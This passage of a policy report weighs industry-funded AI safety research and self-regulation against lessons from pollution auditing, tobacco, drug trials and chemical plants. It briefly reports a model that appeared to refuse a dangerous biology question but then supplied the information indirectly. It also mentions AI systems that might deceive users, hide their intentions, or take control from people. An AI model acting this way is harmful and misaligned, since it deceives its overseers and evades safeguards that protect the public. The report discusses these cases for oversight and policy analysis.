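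A grant adds most when it pays for work that companies would not have done themselves. If a developer would have done the same study within a few months because its customers wanted it, the grant mainly saves the developer money. Research whose benefits are distant or uncertain is less likely to duplicate companies' own work.

Even free knowledge may go unused if applying it is expensive, as with the monitor that Birch declined to install. Suppose a published method would cost a company 25 in computing and delays, and would save the company 20 in accidents and other people 80. The company won't use it, even though the total benefit would be 100. Further research might bring the cost below 20, and then the company would adopt the method without any law. Otherwise, the company needs another incentive, such as a testing requirement or having to pay for the harm to others.

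### A model of the market for AI safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI. Its model has one provider, representing a frontier developer, and several competing businesses that build the provider's AI into their services. These businesses might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The AI lowers the agencies' costs, but its mistakes damage their reputations or lead to penalties. The provider does not bear these losses directly, but it gains from safety because the agencies will pay more for safer AI.

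The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. More training makes accidents rarer, but each extra piece of training data helps less than the last.

When the agencies do some of the training themselves, the total amount each one wants is

k = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β)).

Here b measures how much a lack of safety training costs the agency, and A measures how strongly the agency's profit depends on its costs. λ is the price of a unit of training data, and β is how quickly accidents fall as training increases. If β is 1, k is the square root of bA/λ. Suppose bA is 400 and λ is 4, so the agency wants 10 units. If research cuts the price to 1, the agency wants 20. If fines quadruple b instead, the agency also wants 20. But if accidents cost the agency nothing, b is zero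 and the agency buys no extra training, however cheap it becomes. In this model, research that makes safety cheaper only helps if somebody also makes accidents costly to the agency.

Tsoy's main result is that competition and bargaining have opposing effects on safety investment. Competing agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, partly because an agency with fewer accidents can take business from its rivals. The provider may invest too little, because a safer model benefits every agency but the provider recovers only part of that benefit through its fees. The agencies might together be willing to pay more for a safer model, but they don't because each negotiates separately. Strong competition can also reduce total safety investment, because it leaves the agencies with less profit to protect.

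The model allows a comparison of three things a government could do.

| Policy | Effect on safety | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Audits that enforce a minimum level of safety | Raise it, if the minimum is above what the market already provides | Lower profits; a very strict minimum could make businesses stop using AI or drive the provider out |
| Fines for accidents | Raise it by making accidents more expensive | Lower profits, which might slow the adoption of AI |
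| Subsidies for safety work | Raise it by making safety cheaper, and raise profits too | Cost public money, though taxes on the industry could cover some of it |

Voluntary research funding is most like a government subsidy, because a good finding makes safety cheaper for everyone. But the companies provide the money, so they can choose research that suits them and stop paying.

Tsoy's model covers ordinary errors such as bad advice, but not catastrophic risks. It measures welfare mainly by profits and what consumers get from their purchases, without counting the harm that accidents do to consumers. It also assumes that an auditor can measure safety accurately and a regulator can impose large enough fines, which nobody has yet shown to be possible for the most capable AI models. The results also depend on the model's set-up. Tsoy reports that in an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues,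 with one provider and one business, weak regulation could reduce investment in safety. That effect disappears in Tsoy's model, which includes competition and bargaining over fees.

### Whether safety research favours reckless companies

*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that safety research can backfire when no law makes companies use it, because cautious companies adopt it and slow down while reckless ones ignore it and take the lead. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similar catastrophe.

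**More capable companies improve faster.** They attract more investment, and their models are better at helping to build the next ones. However, the paper concedes that the leading companies currently have similar capabilities despite their different attitudes to safety. If companies that fall behind can catch up, a cautious company loses less by slowing down.

**Caution slows a company down.** Safety tests use computing power, and a failed test can mean weeks of retraining. A cautious company may also turn down profitable contracts. The author thinks this may be the weakest premise, because customers who worry about leaked data might pay more for a safer product, and a reckless company might lose months to an accident. The Hugging Face break-in has already given companies stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety. The author replies that protection against data leaks may do little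 to prevent a catastrophe, and that a dangerous AI system might hide its intentions until it was too late to stop it.

Reckless companies are generally more likely to cause a catastrophe, because they release models with weaker protections and use them internally before they have good evidence that the models are safe. But a cautious company can also be wrong, for example if it relies on a safeguard that fails outside the laboratory.

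**Without a strong push for regulation, cautious companies will adopt more outside research than reckless ones.** This seems likely for expensive safeguards, but every company might adopt a cheap one. Research could also make even the worst company safer than the typical company would otherwise have been.

Research could reduce the overall risk even if all the premises are true. Suppose a cautious company and a reckless one each have a 50% chance of leading the field, and the risk of catastrophe is 4% if the cautious company leads and 10% if the reckless one does. The overall risk is 7%. New research then cuts these risks to 1% and 9%, but using it slows the cautious company down. If the cautious company's chance of leading falls to 40%, the overall risk drops to 5.8%. If that chance falls to 20%, the overall risk rises to 7.4%. The research raises the overall risk only if the chance falls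 below 25%. Nobody has measured any of these quantities for real companies, so this harm is possible but has not been shown to have happened.

The post recommends spending more on lobbying and policy, preferably without cutting research. In the best of its three scenarios, researchers develop safety standards and governments enforce them on everyone. Someone who accepts the argument therefore has a reason to want a law alongside the research, but little reason to cut research.

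### Warning signs and political cover

A related argument on the forum is that companies and governments pay more attention to AI risk after a visible failure, so safety work that prevents small failures also prevents the alarm they would have caused. Companies then spend less on safety, legislators feel less pressure to act, and overall safety returns to where it would have been without the work. This is more worrying if future AI systems might be able to take control from people, because society might not be able to recover from a failure after that point and would need to have learned from smaller ones beforehand.

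One reply is that small failures hurt people, while the political benefit is speculative. The Hugging Face break-in was a very visible warning, and the White House still responded with a voluntary document. Even when a failure prompts action, companies may fix only the fault that embarrassed them. Some safety work also produces warnings instead of suppressing them. An evaluator who finds a dangerous behaviour in a test and publishes it can warn legislators without anyone being hurt. Even the argument's supporters exempt some research, such as ambitious long-term work and methods for verifying a treaty, because it does little to hide today's failures.

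A SecureBio staff member who worked on the OpenAI Foundation grant pointed out that anyone who thought the lost alarm outweighed the added protection should fund work that visibly increases risk, a conclusion almost nobody would accept. The staff member judged that better outbreak detection would do far more good than any harm from companies relaxing their own safeguards, because detection covers only part of the danger and companies still have legal and reputational reasons to be careful.

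The same person's largest concern about the grant was "political cover". OpenAI could point to the gift as proof that it was dealing with the risk, and so escape pressure for more expensive changes. The money comes from the foundation, but the foundation and the company have almost identical boards. Political cover is a form of crowding out, and it can happen even if the research is excellent and nobody interferes with it.

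SecureBio has some protection against a different danger, that the money might lead it to soften its criticism. A separate division with its own budget evaluates AI models, and the grant gives neither OpenAI nor the foundation control over what it publishes. In April 2026, while the grant was still undecided, that division reported that GPT-5.5 sometimes appeared to refuse a dangerous biology question but then gave the information anyway by solving a closely related problem. Publishing this took some independence, but OpenAI can still cite the grant to legislators. The staff member asked the public to keep pressing AI companies and to support regulation, because slowing down can be in everyone's interest even when it isn't in any single company's. Researchers have tested in experiments how far voluntary action weakens support for a law.

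## Controlled experiments on voluntary action, auditors' pay and funding disclosure

An experiment can directly test whether voluntary action weakens support for a law. Researchers randomly choose who hears about the voluntary action, so any later difference in support must come from that information or from chance. Such experiments exist for environmental rules, pollution audits and drug trials, but few cover AI.

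### Whether voluntary action weakens support for a law

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments to test how voters, activists and government officials respond to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Audubon, a bird conservation group, helped them reach the activists. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation.

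The result for activists and officials matters more than the result for voters, because activists organise the campaigns that companies fear and officials help write the rules. Most voters spend little time on environmental policy, so reassuring news might easily sway them. In the model by Maxwell and colleagues, the public can lose when voluntary action weakens its ability to campaign, and this experiment shows that activists' demand for a law can fall.

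Companies may use the same tactic outside environmental policy. In an article for Stanford GSB (2019), the business school where he teaches, Malhotra gives the example of stock market circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall sharply and may head off a tax.

The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. This makes sense because if Alder installs a better monitor and Birch refuses, legislators can point to Birch as the reason for a law. If both install it, that reason disappears, even though either could remove the monitor next year. Wider participation therefore protects the public more now, but it also weakens support for a law more. AI companies can achieve wide participation, at least on paper. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) reports that 16 of them signed the commitments the White House secured in 2023.

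A research grant is a weaker form of voluntary action than the programmes in the experiment, because it doesn't commit the developer to restrain its own conduct. People who notice this difference may not lower their support for a law at all, but those who see only a headline about millions of dollars for AI safety may react much as the participants did. The experiment measured stated support, and legislatures also respond to lobbying, elections and budgets, so a fall in support doesn't show how much less likely a law is to pass.

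*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* reports two studies of how people respond when companies announce a change in their practices. The announcements could increase, rather than reduce, support for a law requiring the same practice, though the effect depended on people's politics. One possible reason is that the announcement alerts people to a problem that needs regulation.

The two results are compatible because the studies asked about different kinds of law. Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws stricter than the voluntary programmes, while the later studies asked about laws requiring all companies to do what some already did. If the same pattern holds for AI, developers that admit embedded evaluators might make it easier to pass a law requiring embedded evaluators and harder to pass one that lets a regulator block a release.

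A limited search found no AI experiments from 2025 or 2026 in which researchers told people about voluntary commitments, safety labels or audits and then measured their support for regulation. The closest is a survey experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. Each proposal favoured either safety or innovation, put either governments or technology companies in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features at random to measure how much each one changed people's choices.

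People in all seven countries strongly supported regulating AI, but cared much less about who should do it. They were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety instead of innovation, but only about 3 points more likely if it put governments in charge instead of companies. For AI in the workplace, respondents had no clear preference between governments and companies. Brazilians slightly preferred companies, and respondents in India and South Africa had no significant preference.

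These results suggest that crowding out could happen with AI. Someone who wants safety but cares little about who provides it might accept a voluntary scheme that looked effective. But Lundgren and Tallberg didn't test this, because they never told respondents that companies had already acted. Their survey also predates the Hugging Face break-in, which may have changed opinions about letting companies regulate themselves.

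*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) did vary what people heard about safeguards, but these were safeguards against painful experiences in an AI model. Respondents imagined working for a company whose model had feelings. The researchers told some that the safeguards were in place, told others that there were none, and gave the rest no information. They then measured support for the company's AI project, not for a law.

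A direct test would be easy to run. Researchers could tell a random third of a sample that developers had funded outside safety research, tell another third that developers had admitted embedded evaluators, and tell the rest nothing. They could then ask everyone whether they support a specific testing requirement. Including legislators' staff would make the results more useful, since developers would most want to reassure them.

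### Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

A law doesn't guarantee reliable information if the companies it covers hire their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India, to study this problem. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid a private firm, which was supposed to measure its pollution in three seasons.

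As safeguards, the rules limited an audit team to 15 plants a year and an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant, and they let the regulator strike off firms that filed false reports. However, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. At the price plants paid, many auditors probably weren't taking all the readings.

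The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system, which ran for two years, and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system worked as follows:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant couldn't look for a lenient one or dismiss one who reported bad news.
2. They paid auditors from a central pool of money raised for the study. The fee was 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the measurements, and in the first year it was the same whatever the auditor found.
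3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings. They tested for the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the rechecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

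Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system, which let the researchers compare auditors' reports with the plants' actual emissions under both systems. About six months after the last audits, they measured pollution at plants in both groups.

In the table, "just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum, and "dust" means fine particles in the smoke from a plant's boiler.

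| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Dust readings that auditors put just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust rechecks that were just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings within the limit after the experiment | 57% | 60%, a difference that could be due to chance |
| Average pollution after the experiment | Baseline | 0.21 standard deviations lower |

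False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Under the old system, auditors often reported numbers slightly below the limit, which made a plant look legal but not suspiciously clean. The new system made this less common but didn't end it.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants they audited under the new rules. Firms that understated pollution for paying clients could evidently measure it properly when they had a reason to, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better auditors.

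Because the changes were made together, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from higher pay alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor with a higher fee and no rechecks could keep the extra money and still invent the readings. Rechecks would do less if plants could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. Random assignment would fail if the fee were too low to pay for the work.

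Paying auditors for accuracy began a year later than the other parts of the new system, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. At the start of the second year, reported pollution under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the old one. It had been falling until then, so the most likely explanation is that auditors became more honest when their pay depended on accuracy. However, the researchers didn't randomise this change, and something else may have caused the jump.

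Honest reports also reduced pollution, but mainly at the dirtiest plants. The number of readings within the limit barely changed, because plants slightly over it had little to fear from an honest auditor. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, compared with over 70% when it was more than ten times the limit.

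The size of the reduction is less certain than the drop in false reports. Part of it comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers estimated the reform's costs at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at about $7,300, but called these figures far from definitive. Two years may be too short to show whether auditors and recheckers would eventually collude.

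The experiment complicates the case for both law and voluntary auditing. Gujarat already had a binding requirement, with closure as a possible penalty, and still got false information because plants controlled their auditors. But the reform relied on that requirement, because the regulator could make a plant accept an auditor it hadn't chosen and punish it for what the auditor found. A developer that dislikes such terms can decline a voluntary evaluation.

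AI evaluation has the same conflict of interest when a developer selects an evaluator, pays it and decides whether to invite it back. OpenAI says payment doesn't depend on the result, which removes one source of pressure, but an evaluator may still want the next contract. Paying evaluators from a central pool could reduce that pressure, though the experiment gives no reason to expect much from this without independent assignment and rechecks.

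The rechecks are the hardest part to copy. In Gujarat, two teams could measure dust from the same boiler with the same equipment and compare the results with a fixed limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. If one team reported 140 and the other found 400, one of them had probably made a mistake or lied. AI developers have no agreed unit for measuring a model's tendency to deceive its users or pursue a hidden goal. Two honest teams might design different tests and reach opposite conclusions, so a disagreement wouldn't show which evaluator was at fault. It would also be hard to pay evaluators for accuracy, since nobody could tell who had been accurate.

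Some claims about AI are more like a pollution reading, because a second team can check them. It can rerun a fixed set of questions on the same version of a model and count the dangerous answers, or check whether Alder's monitor runs on all of the company's agents. The second team needs the same access as the first, and needs it soon, because the developer may change the model. Unannounced checks would also help. Gujarat's plants knew the dates of their audits and could turn on their pollution controls for the day, and a developer could likewise prepare a system for a scheduled evaluation.

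Random assignment would also need some changes. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms trained to do the same work, while few organisations can evaluate the most capable AI models, and they specialise in different dangers. Evaluators also need time to learn how a developer's internal systems work. For complex audits that take time to learn, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year. This would give evaluators that time without letting the developer choose who stays.

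### Whether people believe research that a company paid for

Company-funded research can help to write a law only if legislators and regulators believe it. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) studied whether doctors believe such research. They approached 503 American specialists in internal medicine, and 269 took part, according to *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on a New England Journal of Medicine blog.

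The doctors read short summaries of clinical trials of three invented drugs. The researchers randomly varied the quality of each trial through features such as its size, its length and how many patients dropped out. They also varied the funding disclosure. Some summaries named a drug company and others named the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, so the same trial could appear with different funders.

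The doctors had more confidence in trials with stronger methods and were more willing to prescribe the drugs tested in them. But if a drug company had funded a trial, they rated it as less rigorous, trusted it less and were less willing to act on it. They had the most confidence in NIH-funded trials, according to NEJM Clinician, a publication that summarises research for doctors. Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that doctors marked down good and bad industry-funded trials by similar amounts.

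Discounting all industry-funded studies equally can lead a regulator to ignore good research. Suppose a regulator rates evidence from 0 to 10 and acts only on studies that score at least 7. A careful study deserves 8 and a sloppy one deserves 4. If the regulator takes 2 points off both because a developer paid for them, the careful study drops to 6 and the regulator ignores it. The regulator would have ignored the sloppy study even without the discount.

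Whether readers are wrong to trust company-funded trials less depends on how often company money distorts results. Petrie-Flom Center's *Clinical Research* (2012) reports that Kesselheim and colleagues thought a trial's credibility should depend more on its rigour than on who funded it. But readers can't tell from a summary everything that went wrong in a study, or whether the company has held back other studies with worse results. If company-funded trials favour the company's product more often than other trials do, as observational studies have found, a careful reader has some reason to trust them less even when the methods look sound.

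Later experiments found less scepticism. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (2014), Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues gave each of 354 French family doctors a summary of one of 75 real trials. Drug companies had funded all the trials, and every summary favoured the drug. A third of the doctors saw no funding information, a third saw the company's name, and a third saw both the name and the authors' financial ties to the company. The doctors rated their confidence in the conclusions from 0 to 10.

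Naming the company raised average confidence by 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. Adding the authors' financial ties lowered confidence by 0.4 points compared with no disclosure, which could also be due to chance. The researchers designed the study to detect only large effects, so it could have missed a smaller loss of trust. In another randomised study, *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists judged a trial of an invented antipsychotic drug to be about as reliable whether or not they saw that industry had funded it. They were more critical when the trial reported a positive result.

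Differences between the studies may explain some of the disagreement. The American doctors, unlike the French doctors, knew that the researchers were studying funding disclosure, so they may have paid unusual attention to the funder. The American study also included trials funded by NIH, a trusted public agency, while the French study compared naming a company with giving no funding information. Doctors may trust NIH more than a drug company but still not think less of a trial when only the company is named.

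Disclosing that an AI developer funded a study therefore doesn't reliably protect against biased research. Readers may ignore the disclosure and believe a biased result, or discount all company-funded work equally and reject a sound one. Disclosure is still worth having because a regulator can't investigate a conflict of interest it doesn't know about, but someone also has to examine the study's methods.

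Judging a study's quality is harder in AI safety research than in drug trials. Doctors learn to look for randomisation, large samples and low dropout rates, and the American participants used such signs well. A legislator reading a study of whether a model will deceive its users has fewer agreed signs of quality, and so might rely more on the funder's name than a doctor would. However, none of these experiments tested legislators or AI research.

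The experiments also provide little evidence about funds with mixed backing. A paper from the Alignment Project could name both the British government and OpenAI as backers. Readers might trust it as doctors trusted NIH, distrust it as doctors distrusted drug companies, or fall somewhere in between. How the fund selects projects should matter more than who backs it, but readers may see only the backers' names.

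The French study also cannot show how people react when a company pays for research that embarrasses it, because all of the study's summaries favoured the company's drug. Readers who suspect that funding leads to favourable results have less reason to doubt an unfavourable result. For example, METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring system, and that finding is hard to dismiss as a favour to Anthropic.

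## Evidence from tobacco, medicine, chemicals, cars and nuclear power

Experiments can isolate the effect of one payment or one disclosure, but they rarely last more than a few years. Other industries have decades of experience with company-funded research under different laws. Tobacco companies paid for research when almost no law required them to test their products, while drug companies pay for tests that are legally required. Chemical, car and nuclear power companies fall between these extremes.

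### Tobacco companies and the choice of questions

Two American surgeons linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and research in a major medical journal confirmed the link in 1950. In 1954 the heads of the largest US tobacco companies and John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm, founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill convinced the executives that they would do better to support science than to shun it. Their money amplified the views of scientists who doubted that smoking caused disease, which kept the controversy going.

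The tobacco companies paid for all of the committee's work. A board of outside scientists advised on grants, and many of the researchers did respectable work on the general biology of disease. Industry lawyers also picked some projects because they would be useful in lawsuits and hearings. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke* describes how the lawyers' role in managing the industry's science became clearer over time. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* reports that the committee's associate scientific director, Robert Hockett, came from a foundation that sugar companies had set up in 1943 to fund research supporting their position.

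A fund like this can mislead the public without faking any results. Suppose it pays for 100 sound studies of lung cancer, 95 on genes, viruses and stress and only 5 on cigarettes. Every paper may be correct, yet a newspaper reader will think that scientists mostly suspect causes other than smoking. An AI developer could do something similar by funding good research on many problems but not on the one that might delay its next model. Peer review of each study wouldn't reveal this bias, because it comes from the fund's choice of which studies to pay for.

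The US government also relied on the companies. The National Cancer Institute invited their representatives to help plan a less hazardous cigarette because it assumed that manufacturers wanted safer cigarettes and because it needed their technical knowledge. Governments now have reason to consult AI developers for their technical knowledge too.

No US law required companies to prove that cigarettes were safe before selling them, and Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco only in 2009, 55 years after the research committee began. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* blames the industry's disinformation for significant delays in dealing with the harm from tobacco. Nobody can say how much of the delay the research programme caused, because the companies also lobbied, advertised and fought lawsuits.

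Courts and governments eventually acted against the research bodies. A 1998 settlement between the companies and US states dissolved the council and two similar organisations. In 2006, in a racketeering case brought by the federal government, Judge Gladys Kessler found that the major companies had formed a continuing illegal "enterprise" to deceive the public and would probably keep doing so. She barred them from rebuilding the research bodies in any form. An international tobacco treaty also requires governments to protect their health policies from the industry's interests. It had 176 parties by July 2012, though the United States had signed but not ratified it.

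The tobacco companies publicly denied a danger they privately knew about, while OpenAI and Anthropic openly acknowledge that their models could cause serious harm. Safety research can also improve an AI model, whereas research has not made cigarettes safe. The tobacco case is therefore good evidence that a funder who picks the research questions can shape a public debate, but not that AI companies are acting in bad faith.

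### Medicine: compulsory tests and compulsory fees

A drug company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, and since 1962 the company has had to show in controlled trials that the drug works. The company usually pays for those trials itself, so medicine shows how company funding affects results even when the law requires the research.

In 2017, Lundh and colleagues compared industry-sponsored trials with other trials in a review for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. The review combined 75 studies that together covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Industry-sponsored trials produced favourable results on a treatment's effectiveness 27% more often than other trials, and reached favourable overall conclusions 34% more often. If 50 of every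 100 other trials had favourable results and 50 had favourable conclusions, the figures for sponsored trials would be about 64 and 67.

Sponsored trials did at least as well as others on the usual quality checks, such as keeping doctors and patients unaware of who received which treatment, so sloppy methods don't explain the gap. Some of the difference may be innocent, because a company has little reason to pay for a large trial of a drug that looks unpromising. But a company can also compare its drug with a weak rival treatment, measure the outcomes on which its drug does best, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. An earlier version of the review, which covered 48 studies, found that sponsored research was also less likely to find harms, according to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*.

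Readers of published statin trials may learn little about the sponsor's role. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* covers 192 trials that compared a statin, a type of cholesterol-lowering drug, with another drug. The conclusions favoured the drug under test in 49% of the trials and the comparison drug in 15%. All but three trials measured only a stand-in for health, such as a cholesterol level. Articles on 95 of the trials disclosed industry funding, but only 20 of those articles explained what the sponsor had done. In 19 of the 20, the sponsor had supplied the drug, analysed data or helped to write the article.

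Clinical trials that industry funds jointly with others favour the sponsor's product somewhat less often than trials it funds alone. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports favourable results in 80% of 106 trials with mixed funding and 92% of 303 trials funded only by industry. Co-funders may have protected the researchers' independence, or they may have chosen to study treatments that were less certain to work.

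Unlike journal readers, FDA staff can demand a company's trial data, analyse the data themselves and refuse approval. A sponsor's favourable wording should therefore influence them less than it influences doctors who read the published paper. Outsiders who read an AI developer's safety results have so far been closer to the doctors' position, since they often cannot rerun the tests.

Drug companies also pay for the FDA's reviews. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, a company that applies for approval owes a fee whatever the FDA decides, and it cannot choose its reviewer. The FDA used the fees to hire more staff and accepted target dates for its decisions, and reviews became much faster. Companies still had to test their drugs. An AI developer that funds outside research, by contrast, decides whether to give, to whom and for how long.

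Critics object that the fees have made the FDA dependent on the companies it regulates. The fees now cover more than half the cost of reviewing drugs. The law authorizing them expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates the terms with industry. The FDA could lose much of its staff if the law lapsed, so it has a reason to keep the companies content, even though no single company can withdraw its fee.

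The target dates attracted separate criticism. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had more serious safety problems than drugs approved at other times. They took this as a sign that reviewers had rushed. The FDA disputed their data, and drugs approved just before a deadline may have been harder to review. Slow reviews can also harm patients by delaying drugs that could help them. A government that wanted AI developers to pay for compulsory testing could avoid some of these problems by fixing the fee for longer and excluding developers from negotiations over deadlines.

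### Chemicals: what members of a voluntary programme did

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careless companies hurt the reputation of careful ones. In October 1989 the industry's US trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes, and required every member to adopt it.

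The codes listed more than 100 management practices but did not specify how much pollution to cut. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), point out that a company could have met the requirement for ongoing waste reduction by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association threatened to remove persistent offenders, but at the time of the study it had never expelled anyone for falling short.

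Federal law made it possible to check whether the programme worked, because plants must report their emissions to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) whether or not they belong to a voluntary programme. King and Lenox used the same kind of reports as Maxwell and colleagues. Their sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Of these companies, 130 were in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

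King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, because a pound of arsenic does more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They divided the pounds of each chemical released by the size of spill that triggers an emergency report, which is 1 pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for rubbing alcohol. A plant that released 10 pounds of arsenic and 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol would score 10 + 1, or 11. They then predicted each plant's score from its size and the kind of chemicals it made, and measured how far the actual score was above or below the prediction.

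Companies in the programme were dirtier than comparable companies when it began, and afterwards they improved more slowly relative to their sectors. The industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly 50% over the period, but only non-members improved faster after 1990 than before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed public attention towards non-members.

These comparisons have a selection problem because companies chose whether to join. Those that found pollution hardest to cut may have been the keenest to join, and they would have improved slowly with or without the programme. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than non-members. King and Lenox therefore ran a second analysis that controlled for permanent differences between companies. The gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, but the estimate was imprecise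 because it relied on the few companies that joined or left after 1990.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with selection differently, by looking for influences on a company's decision to join that should not directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme for reasons unrelated to that plant's pollution. This let them estimate the effect of membership by comparing plants that such influences pushed into the programme with plants that they did not. The method fails if the pressure in New Jersey leads Dow to develop a cleaner process that it also uses in Louisiana.

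Membership raised a plant's weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme, based on data from 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Pollution across all plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase would cancel roughly four years of that decline.

The size of this effect is uncertain. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of the study by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, measured pollution per employee at 2,735 plants. Members polluted about 20% more than non-members in a simple comparison, but only 3% to 5% more after correcting for selection, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The plausible range ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. Both versions relied on companies' own emissions reports and used the number of employees in place of a plant's output, which no public source records. There is strong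 evidence that Responsible Care did not cut pollution much, but weaker evidence that it made pollution worse.

The programme did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate dropped to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would still save $180 million a year. Companies may have taken the safety codes more seriously because an explosion wrecks their own plant and injures their own workers, while other people bear most of the harm from emissions. By the same reasoning, AI developers should need less outside pressure to stop their agents from leaking company secrets than to prevent harms that fall mainly on other people.

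King and Lenox concluded that voluntary programmes may need penalties imposed by well-informed outsiders. The association later moved part of the way towards this. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender of Responsible Care answered the criticism by citing a new management system and a security programme with outside verification. The Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* cites a government report that credited King and Lenox's research with helping to improve the programme. From 2005, every member had to obtain third-party certification.

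*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no detectable effect from certification. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period. Certifiers may have confirmed that companies had the right procedures without requiring any particular result. In the Gujarat experiment, by contrast, auditors compared emissions with a legal limit, and the regulator could close a plant that exceeded it. If AI certification also covered only procedures, a company could be certified while its models remained as dangerous as before.

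### Cars: research that both sides paid for

*Will the Circle Be Unbroken* (Bachmann 2007) traces the US government's modern air quality standards to the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970. Carmakers and regulators then spent years fighting over how much to cut exhaust fumes, and neither side trusted the other's research on whether cutting car pollution would make people healthier. Kennedy and Crumbly, in *Automotive Emissions Research*, quote Congressman David Stockman, who complained in 1978 that the fights had obscured this more basic question about health.

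In 1980 the EPA and the motor industry created the Health Effects Institute to do research that both could accept. The institute typically gets half of its money from the EPA and half from the industry, which in 2000 included 28 contributing makers of vehicles and engines. An independent board governs the institute, one committee of scientists oversees its research, and another reviews the results. The arrangement has lasted. EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) records a $25 million grant for 2015 to 2020, and HigherGov lists a federal grant toward the institute's plan for 2025 to 2030.

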